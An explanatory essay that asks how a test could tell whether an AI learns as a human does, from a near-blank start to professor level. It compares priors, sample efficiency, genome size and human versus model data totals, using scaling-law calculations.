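# Testing whether an AI can learn as a human does, from a near-blank start to university professor

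## What the question asks

A newborn has no language and almost no knowledge of the world. Some thirty years later, the same person may be a university professor who teaches a subject and adds new results to it. A single brain does all this learning, from first words to original research, in roughly 175,000 waking hours (thirty years at sixteen hours a day). Nobody has yet shown an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does the same from a comparable start and with a comparable amount of experience. AI systems match or beat experts on many professional examinations, but they have trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

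These facts are compatible because they concern different things. An examination result shows a system's capability, meaning what it can do at a given moment. It doesn't show how the system came to have that capability: what it started with, how much experience it needed and how much of the work people did for it. These are all aspects of learning, so a test of whether an AI can learn as a human does has to examine them.

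### Why an exam score means less for a machine

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification is an international credential for investment professionals, with three levels of examination. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on 980 mock questions from across the three levels. The six most recent were "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and they passed every level. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 97.6% of the Level I questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 94.3% of those at Level II. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, failed all three levels. The scores for written answers at Level III are less reliable than the multiple-choice scores, because another language model marked them and such markers tend to favour long answers.

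If a human candidate had produced the same answers, an employer would conclude that this person can learn difficult material in general, because nobody is born knowing how to value a bond. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn, whereas a program may have reached the same strength without one, because its designers can write the knowledge in or supply unlimited training data. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right responses and handles each new situation by retrieving the nearest stored one. With enough stored situations it would play any video game well, even though it hardly generalises at all.

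OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, goes some way in this direction. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. In 2019 Chollet also claimed that deep-learning systems in general were close to the lookup table. That claim is now dated, but the argument about scores does not depend on it.

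It is harder to establish how closely a score follows the supply of training text. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) reports that an openly available model scored 51.94% on the American licensing examination for nuclear reactor operators before any special training. The researchers point out that medical and legal writing is plentiful on the web, while knowledge of reactor operations is found in regulatory and vendor documents. But their model was small enough to run on one workstation, and the models that had passed the medical and bar examinations were leading commercial systems, so the lower score could reflect scarce text, a weaker model, or both.

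In the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter write that a good bar-exam result predicts competence in a human lawyer but measures only test performance in a language model, because such models "don't really learn". Their warning about scores is sound, but their claim about learning is too strong. A procedure that starts from random numbers and ends with a model able to pass a finance examination is learning in the ordinary technical sense, though it may differ a great deal from what a person does. For many purposes the difference is irrelevant, and Chollet grants that performance on a task is the right measure whenever that task is all one wants from the system.

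### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that turns a passage of text into probabilities for what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that start at random values and change during training. Current models have billions of them. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses a very large body of text split into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Facts, grammar and some skill at reasoning accumulate in the weights because they all improve the predictions.

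A pretrained model only continues text. To make it answer questions or write programs on request, developers train it further. Fine-tuning adjusts the model in the same way as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training changes the weights to make highly rated attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a recent version of this sequence. The developers trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. They then combined the specialists by distillation, in which a single model wrote its own answers and training moved its probabilities closer to those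 of the specialists.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. What users type doesn't change them unless the developers collect it and train the model again. For this reason, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) say in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that models in use learn "essentially nothing". They also criticize the training itself, because engineers select the data, design the objective of each stage and settle the order of the stages by trial and error. Human experts therefore do part of the learning that a child does for itself.

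A model with fixed weights can still pick up a task from its input. If a user supplies the rules of an invented card game and a few sample hands, the model may play passably for the rest of the conversation. This is called in-context learning, and the ability is gone in a new conversation without the rules. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines "assistance" as a change in the input that makes a task easier while the system's stored state remains the same. In lasting learning, earlier work leaves something in the stored state that reduces the least work a later task requires, under the same limit on input. The user's rules are assistance. If the developers fine-tuned the model on thousands of hands and it then needed less help to play, that would be learning.

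Saved notes complicate this division. An AI agent, a model that can act over many steps with the help of surrounding software, can write files and read them in a later session. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from this. The weights stayed frozen and every game began with an empty context, but between rounds each model could revise a store of notes, strategies and small Python programs based on its training games. The researchers then scored each model on separate games that it could not study. In the harder of two chess settings, where a draw counted as half a win, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from about zero to 36.9%. Several other models hardly improved.

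Fable 5 also had the highest final average across the board games chess, Go and Hex. But up to the point where its curve flattened, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000 of learning cost, against 57 for Fable 5. These figures measure improvement per dollar, which depends on the providers' prices, rather than per game played. The models were presumably also pretrained on a great deal of chess, so the experiment doesn't show how a learner without that background would do.

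### Turing's child machine

The idea of reaching an adult mind by educating a childlike machine goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wanted a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation, and he said he would be surprised if it needed more than a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need about fifty years to write a billion digits, provided they never discarded any work. He wanted a faster method, which led him to the idea of educating the machine.

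Turing attributed the state of an adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that one would not call education. He suggested programming a child's mind and teaching it, instead of programming an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

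Turing did not expect the first child machine to succeed. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, though it was meant to be faster. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. Since the experimenter judges each machine by how well it learns, the proposal includes a rough test of learning.

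Turing also pointed out that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. He therefore wanted a language in which the teacher could also give orders. Present practice fits this reasoning. Models are first pretrained, which draws a correction from every token of text, and then trained by reinforcement learning, which has a much sparser signal.

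He worried less about the machine's lack of a body. It could not do physical chores such as filling a coal scuttle, but he cited the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that teaching can work wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He did not know whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess or to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them, so he recommended trying both. He had little evidence, having taught one child machine a few things by a method he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

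A current language model begins roughly as Turing proposed, with general machinery that hasn't yet learned anything. But his assumption about the amount of education is wrong by a wide margin.

### What a test has to fix

Measuring Turing's components requires more exact terms. A prior is anything a learner brings to a task before seeing the task's data, whether inborn, designed or learned earlier. A doctoral student's priors include some twenty years of schooling, and a pretrained model's include everything pretraining left in its weights. A learner with a near-blank start has learning machinery and some inborn biases but no learned knowledge of the world. Writers often call this a *tabula rasa*, or "blank slate", although Chollet and many psychologists doubt that humans ever start quite blank. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a stated level of skill.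 Turing's assumption about education in effect requires the machine to be about as sample-efficient as a child.

Thirty years of learning also requires continual learning and open-ended learning, which a single task does not. Continual learning means learning from a stream of experience without losing what one learned before. For example, a chemistry professor can still read and do fractions. Open-ended learning has no fixed list of tasks, and the learner also chooses what to learn next, as a researcher must once there is no syllabus to follow.

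A whole-course test, which follows a single learner from a near-blank start to the level of a professor, must specify a starting point, an input, a scoring rule and an end point. Changing any of these can change the result. For example, a pretrained model might master an unfamiliar board game in fifty games, while an adult beginner needs a hundred. The model is the more sample-efficient learner if only those games count, but the result probably reverses when the count also includes all the text the model was pretrained on and the human's childhood.

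The tester must choose a unit for the input, such as hours, tokens or attempts, and set a rule about help. The rule should allow teaching, since parents and teachers choose much of what a child encounters, but filtering a training set for the exact skills in the final examination is a different kind of help. The tester must also decide whether saved notes count as part of the learner. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for assessing artificial general intelligence (AGI), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

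Burnell and colleagues score what a system can accomplish and deliberately leave aside how it does so. Learning is one of the ten faculties on their list, and they report large gaps in the existing tests for it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) contrasts definitions of general intelligence based on performance with definitions like Chollet's, which compare how much data a system needs, regardless of the highest level it reaches. The same system can pass under one kind of definition and fail under the other. A performance definition may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, and a definition based on acquiring skill may be so tied to one class of puzzle that it measures aptitude for those puzzles.

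The end point matters as much as the starting point. Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as their human baseline, and a system could beat the median of that sample and still be far below a professor's level. Harder exam questions would not be enough to test for that level. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and its makers, quoted in the University of Sydney article, say that high accuracy on it would not by itself suggest an ability to do research autonomously. A professor has to find questions as well as answer them, so the final stage of a whole-course test must include original work, judged by people competent in the field.

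## What the learner may start with

A test that begins from a "near-blank" state needs a number or rule that defines "near-blank", because the starting state can change a learner's apparent efficiency many times over. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained an image-recognition network to read house numbers in street photographs. The network needed about 20 passes through the training images when it started from random weights, but only one when it started with weights learned from pictures of aeroplanes, cars, cats and other everyday things.

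Even random weights are not a completely blank start. This network was convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small feature detectors at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that a shape is the same wherever it appears. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning* that, by the no-free-lunch theorem in mathematics, no learning method does well on every possible kind of data, so a learner that generalizes at all must favour some patterns over others. The tester can therefore only decide how much built-in help is fair, and the obvious comparison is a newborn child.

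### What infants bring

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has argued that infants have several systems of "core knowledge" about objects, agents, number and space. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), which draws partly on her work, reports that infants as young as two months expect an object to move as a connected, bounded whole, which helps them separate it from the background. They start to group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognize individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months.

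Infants also have inborn drives and preferences that affect what they learn from. Newborns turn towards faces and speech. The preference for faces may be very simple, since Dupoux and colleagues describe it as a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. They also list direct gaze, the high-pitched speech that adults use with babies, objects that move by themselves, hunger and pain. Such signals direct attention, change how strongly the child learns from an event, or switch the child from one way of learning to another.

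Researchers disagree about how much of this is inborn. An ability that appears early may still be learned, since a two-month-old who is awake for eight hours a day has had nearly 500 hours of experience. Infants are surprised by "impossible" events such as magic tricks. Dupoux and colleagues attribute this to a model the child has built by observation, which predicts what happens next and whose prediction the trick violates. Zador puts much more weight on the genome. He doubts that any learning method could explain why a colt can walk within hours of birth. He also cites closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

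The animal cases rule out learning more firmly than the infant studies do, but it isn't clear how far they apply to people. Zador himself calls humans an outlier, because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. The evidence on faces suggests that people are born with a rough preference for them, which experience then refines. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) lists recognizing face-like shapes in the womb among the abilities that development seems to hard-code. At six months, human infants are as good at telling monkey faces apart as human ones, but by nine months they have specialized in human faces.

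### How much fits in a genome

Nobody can list exactly what a newborn knows, but the size of the genome puts a rough limit on how much it could be. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes (GB). Only part of this concerns the brain. The weights of a leading language model take up terabytes, thousands of times more than the genome.

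In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this comparison to argue against the idea that evolution was humanity's pretraining. The human genome is too small to hold a pretrained model's weights. He puts it at 3 GB, which counts a whole byte for each base, but the correct figure is smaller and so strengthens his point. He concludes that evolution probably found good hyperparameters (settings such as how fast to learn) and good loss functions (the quantities that learning tries to reduce), and that the equivalent of training the weights happens within a lifetime.

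Zador makes a similar calculation for the brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain rather than a list of connections. A very short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can specify a huge network.

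The genome's small size proves less than Dwarkesh Patel takes from it. The genome cannot store a brain connection by connection, but it could still encode some skills or knowledge. Its 0.75 GB would hold more than a thousand books as plain text. Spiders are born ready to hunt, so at least some genomes produce specific skills as well as general learning rules.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much skill a short code can carry. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one. The small network receives labels for two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair builds the whole large network. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, fitted the small network to the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. In effect they looked for a code *G* that makes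 the following quantity small:

$$J = E_0(G) + \gamma H(G)$$

Here *E*₀ is the large network's error on the task before any training of its own, *H* is the size of the code, and γ sets how much size matters.

On handwritten digits, a network built from a code 322 times smaller than itself got 94% of answers right before training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. On the everyday pictures, a code 92 times smaller gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training. For the video game BeamRider, initial performance remained excellent with a code about 3,500 times smaller, which reduces 3.3 million weights to fewer than a thousand numbers. A short code can therefore carry a strong bias and even a finished skill. But each network did one narrow task, so the same ratios may not hold for a language model, whose contents are more varied.

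The rebuilt networks started at a higher level, but on the everyday pictures they learned no faster from there. Their learning curves matched the later part of the curve for a network that started from random weights. This is less surprising because the formula rewards low error at birth and has no term for later learning. In some transfers to a new task, the compressed start sped up learning, but in one, from handwritten digits to pictures of clothing, it was slightly worse than random weights. Because a better start can be mistaken for better learning, a tester should record both where a learning curve starts and how steeply it rises.

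Dwarkesh Patel makes a further argument that does not depend on the genome. Even if pretraining only supplies what evolution gives humans, he argues, a pretrained model should then learn each new skill with little further teaching, as an educated person does. He says developers still need hundreds of human experts to produce examples and marking schemes for each one. This applies to skills that developers train into the weights. Models can also pick up some tasks from a few examples in their input, so the effort needed to teach a new skill depends partly on whether it has to last.

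### What adults bring to a video game

Researchers can measure the strength of human priors by removing the cues those priors rely on. Dubey and colleagues built a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing its underlying structure or shortest solution. For each version, they recruited a separate group of 120 people online, told them which keyboard keys to use but not what the goal was, and gave them up to 30 minutes to play.

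| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
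| Objects drawn as blocks and hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All cues to objects, meaning, usable surfaces and similarity masked | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the fully masked version, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the level. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the pay. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty if it leaves out those who quit.

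The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so the researchers used a smaller one for comparison. Their agent learned by reinforcement from random weights, with an added reward for curiosity. Hiding the objects, their meaning or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. When similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many steps. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which has a built-in preference for visual similarity.

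These results show that priors account for much of human speed, but not that they account for all of it. In an early trial on a small game, people needed about 3,000 inputs and the agent about 4 million, a ratio of more than 1,300. Masking the visual cues in the larger game slowed people by a factor of about eleven, to 20 minutes. At the same rate of input, that would be about 60,000 inputs, still far below 4 million. The remaining gap could be due to better learning or to priors that the masking left in place. The players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left, and that games have goals. The agent also dates from 2018, and later methods learn from less play.

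The experiment also does not separate inborn priors from learned ones, such as the knowledge that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues note that the priors whose removal hurt performance most, those about objects and visual similarity, are also the ones that infants show earliest. This fits Spelke's account, although the evidence comes from one game. Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game with hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

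### Building the priors in

If priors matter this much, giving them to a machine should make it learn faster. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* with an agent called EMPA. It starts with the ideas that the world consists of objects, that objects belong to classes, that some objects chase or avoid others, that things happen when objects touch, and that a game has conditions for winning and losing. It then has to learn which rules hold in each game.

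EMPA represents each possible set of rules as a short program θ and rates it by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\,p(\theta)$$

The probability of a set of rules, given the observed states *s* and the agent's actions *a*, is proportional to the rules' prior probability multiplied by how well they predict the states. EMPA then uses the most probable rules to simulate the game and plan. To explore, it brings together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet observed touching.

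The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, drawn as plain coloured blocks so that appearance gave no clues. They measured efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth of and ten times that of people on 79 games. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning method that started without EMPA's prior knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, including 45 on which it was more than 1,000 times less efficient. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to solve two levels and did not solve the others within a million steps.

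EMPA had a great deal of help, however. It received a symbolic description of the objects and their positions, so it never had to learn to see. The rules it could consider were also written in the same description language as the games. This choice of language is a strong prior, even though Tsividis and colleagues give all the possible rule sets equal prior probability. With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, but singling one out takes only about 125 bits, or one well-chosen yes-or-no answer per bit. This helps to explain why a few hundred steps can be enough. The researchers leave open whether the method would work as well in a world that fits its language less closely. They also accept that a system with less built in might learn equivalent priors.

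### An outer loop and an inner loop

People wrote EMPA's priors by hand, whereas evolution produced those of infants. Dupoux and colleagues propose to imitate evolution with two nested loops. Their learner has three parts: system A learns by observing, system B learns by acting, and system M controls what the other two learn from and when. The outer loop adjusts a "genetic code" φ, and the inner loop is a single simulated life. With *S*ᵢ standing for the states of A and B together after step *i*, the scheme is:

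$$\phi_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\, \mathcal{L}(S_0, S_1, \dots, S_K)$$

$$\text{where}\quad (S_0, M) = \mathrm{Init}(\phi) \quad\text{and}\quad S_{i+1} = \mathrm{Update}(S_i, M, Env)$$

The second line describes the life. At birth, the code φ sets the initial states of A and B and all of M. At each step *i*, experience in the environment *Env* changes A and B, while M stays fixed. The first line describes evolution. The outer loop searches for a code that minimizes 𝓛, a score computed at the end of each life from the whole sequence of states, from birth (0) to the last step (*K*). Because the score covers the whole life, it can reward fast learning as well as ability at birth, which the formula of Shuvaev and colleagues could not.

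Nobody has built this system. A complete life gives the outer loop just one data point, so Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points of its own. The simulated world would have to be realistic and run faster than real time. They suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied and less predictable.

The scheme also explains why human and machine totals are hard to compare. Zador observes that training a neural network has to do the work of both loops, because it must extract what evolution gave animals as well as what an animal learns in its life. It would be unfair to count both loops for a machine but only one for a child. But a developer could also hide teaching in the outer loop. If the simulated lives included chemistry lessons, the code could carry some chemistry into the next "birth". This could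 not have happened in human evolution, because people took their present biological form long before there were universities. We can be sure that a newborn knows no chemistry because of that history, rather than because of the size of the genome.

### Three starting rules

The strictest rule would require the system to start with random weights, with only its architecture and learning procedure built in. If it reached professor level, that would show that these and a human amount of experience are enough. The system would have done more than any person does, because no animal, as Dupoux and colleagues note, starts from a randomly initialized network. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the system might learn as well as a child but lack what a child is born with.

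Another rule would cap the size of the start, with 0.75 GB as a generous limit. The count should include everything the system has at birth: initial weights, learning rules, drives and the program that unpacks them. A language model with 1.5 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, would just fit under this cap with all its pretraining intact, so the rule also has to restrict what is used to make the start. It would ban text and any school or university material, but allow simulated worlds with objects, agents and physical forces. A pass would then show learning from a start roughly comparable to a newborn's, which is what a whole-course test is meant to examine. The exact limit would be somewhat arbitrary, because nobody knows how much of the genome concerns the brain or how efficiently it is coded.

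The most permissive rule would allow a pretrained model. This test is the easiest to run and resembles asking how fast a graduate can learn an unfamiliar subject. A pass would show that the model can build on what it has already learned, as the best models did when they improved at chess by keeping notes. It would show that a machine had gone from a near-blank start to professor level only if the tester also counted the pretraining text as part of the experience.

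## How much a human takes in, and how much a model does

A tester who counts pretraining text as part of a model's experience needs to total the experience of both the model and the person. Words are the easiest unit to count, since people hear and read them and language models train on them.

### Words

Researchers commonly assume that a child has encountered about 100 million words by age 13. According to a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, this number comes from a study that found that children aged 2 to 48 months hear a few million adult words a year. At that rate, a child would hear tens of millions by age 12. The organizers of BabyLM, a competition for training language models on child-sized amounts of text, round this up to 100 million.

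In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates how many words a person takes in by adulthood, assuming that people hear and read 2,000 words an hour. Sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years is about 105,000 hours, which gives 210 million words. He rounds this to 200 million tokens. Counting each word as one token makes the total slightly low, but not by enough to matter here.

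Some developers publish the size of their training text. DeepSeek-V3 had 14.8 trillion tokens, Llama 3.1 had 15 trillion, Qwen 3 had 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout had 40 trillion. Dwarkesh Patel puts frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, at tens to hundreds of trillions. The size of the gap depends on which totals one divides:

| Words a person takes in | Tokens a model trains on | Ratio |
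|---|---|---|
| 200 million (to adulthood) | 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 200 million (to adulthood) | 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| 100 million (to age 13) | 40 trillion | 400,000 |
| 100 million (to age 13) | 100 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Dwarkesh Patel puts the gap at close to a millionfold, but a gap that large would require more training text than any of the four published totals. The LessWrong author puts it at roughly four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold, but the essay's own figures give at least 148,000. The extra years a professor needs make little difference to the gap. At 2,000 words an hour, thirty years come to 350 million words. If heavy reading doubled that, 15 trillion tokens would still be more than 20,000 times as much.

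The two essays draw opposite conclusions from this gap. Dwarkesh Patel, writing in June 2026, concludes that people learn more efficiently and that developers cannot match this by enlarging current models. The LessWrong author thinks that most of the gap "dissolves" on inspection, because people bring years of earlier learning to each task, take in much more than words and have very large brains. Developers have also had little reason to use data sparingly while the web supplied plenty of it.

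### What the senses add

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a small child gets more data through its eyes than a language model gets from text. According to the LessWrong essay, his 2024 slides assumed 2 million optic-nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second for the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in its first four years, for a total of about 1,150 terabytes (TB). He estimated a model's text at 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 20 TB, which would give the child about 57 times as much data.

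In a later interview, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported, he put the flow through the optic nerve much lower, at 2 megabytes a second. Over 16,000 hours that makes 115 TB, which he rounded to 100 TB. He also raised his estimate for text to between 20 and 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, which he also rounded to 100 TB. By this count, a four-year-old has seen about as much raw data as a large language model is trained on.

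Measurements of the retina support the lower figure. The LessWrong author cites a 2006 study by Koch and colleagues, who measured signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. That is about 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of the 10 bytes LeCun's slides assumed. The author adds only 20% for the second eye, because both eyes see nearly the same scene, and gets 1.5 megabytes a second, close to LeCun's later number.

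At that rate, a child receives about 300 TB of visual data by the age of 12. A text of 40 trillion tokens takes up 80 TB, so the child's total is about four times as large. But because much of any text is predictable, the author estimates that a token carries only about 4 bits of information. By that measure, the text contains 20 TB of information, and the child's total is fifteen times as large. The author did not make a similar allowance for repetition in what a child sees from one minute or day to the next.

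Dwarkesh Patel's total for all the senses is far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The estimates differ almost entirely because they convert a second of experience into tokens differently. His range works out to between 25 and several hundred tokens per waking second, while dividing the retinal rate by 4 bits per token gives 3 million. Neither conversion measures how much a child can learn in that second, since an hour of looking at a blank wall sends the brain many bits but teaches it almost nothing.

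People who are blind, deaf or both provide more direct evidence on whether the volume of sensory data matters. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who replied to the LessWrong essay, recalls, without having checked the figure, that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. In his view, people born blind and deafblind people are as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. *The data black hole at the center of AI* makes the same argument. If the volume of visual data explained why people learn from so few words, blind people should need many more, and neither writer knows of any sign that they do.

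This is good evidence against sheer volume as the explanation, but it doesn't show that perception is unimportant. If vision supplied 99% of 300 TB, the remaining 3 TB would still be thousands of times the size of 100 million words of text. A blind child handles objects, moves about and notices the effects of its actions through touch and sound. Helen Keller, whom Turing cited, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and she later had a private teacher.

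Dwarkesh Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no count, and a child with signing parents may see about as much language as a hearing child hears. Byrnes also points out that many frontier models train on images, so a fair comparison would count those as part of the model's input.

### What a larger model would save

Brain size is another possible explanation. The brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Dwarkesh Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters (weights). The LessWrong post uses a rumoured figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which makes the brain about 15 times larger than that model, counting each synapse as one parameter. Larger models generally need less data to reach a given level of performance, so a brain-sized model might need much less.

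Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured this trade-off. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text exactly. The term with *N* is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the loss added by limited data.

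Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget fixes the product of *N* and *D*. A model is "compute-optimal" if no other split between size and data would give a lower loss for that budget. At this point, a small increase in *N* reduces the size term by exactly as much as the matching decrease in *D* raises the data term:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

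The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β. Now suppose that the model has unlimited parameters. The size term disappears, and the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, *D*′, given by:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\text{so that}\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

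The saving depends only on the two exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues found α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper, refitted the formula, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used a different body of text and assumed that the two exponents were equal.

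| Source of the constants | α | β | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |

*The data black hole at the center of AI* gives a saving of about ten times, which is close enough. For a model only 15 times larger, the same formula gives a saving of about four times. If this formula applies to brains, brain size explains very little of the gap, which is at least 50,000-fold. Dwarkesh Patel claims that other constants would not change the nature of the result, and they would have to be very different to change it. With equal exponents the saving is 2 to the power 1/β, so a thousandfold saving requires exponents of about 0.1, less than a third of the measured ones.

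The result depends on starting from a compute-optimal model. Besiroglu and colleagues put the optimum at about 20 tokens per parameter, and Dwarkesh Patel's rough figures for frontier models (5 trillion parameters, perhaps 100 trillion tokens) match that ratio. But developers often train small models on far more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula implies that unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 80 with the original constants and 175 with the refitted ones. Some of small models' training data therefore makes up for their size, but even this saving is hundreds of times too small to close the gap.

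### Where the formula may not hold

*Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) points out that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models trained on each piece of text only once. A person can reread a page or think about it for a week. The formula may not fit training that makes several passes through the same data.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found one. They limited their models to 200 million tokens, which happens to equal Dwarkesh Patel's figure for a person, and allowed unlimited computing. They made 8 to 16 passes through the text and used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small and discourages memorization. With *N* in billions of parameters, the loss followed:

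$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

The exponent for model size is 1.02, three times the value Hoffmann and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues conclude that larger models help more when training makes better use of the data. But their formula implies that the benefit soon shrinks, as a model with 1.4 billion parameters already has a loss within 0.04 of the limit of 3.43. They reached losses below that limit by changing the training method, so the limit came from the earlier method rather than the data.

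Diffusion language models produce a passage by refining all of it over several steps, instead of writing one token after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to them and found similar exponents, although making the best use of a given compute budget took 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Unlimited size would therefore reduce the data these models need by about the same proportion as it would for models that write one token at a time.

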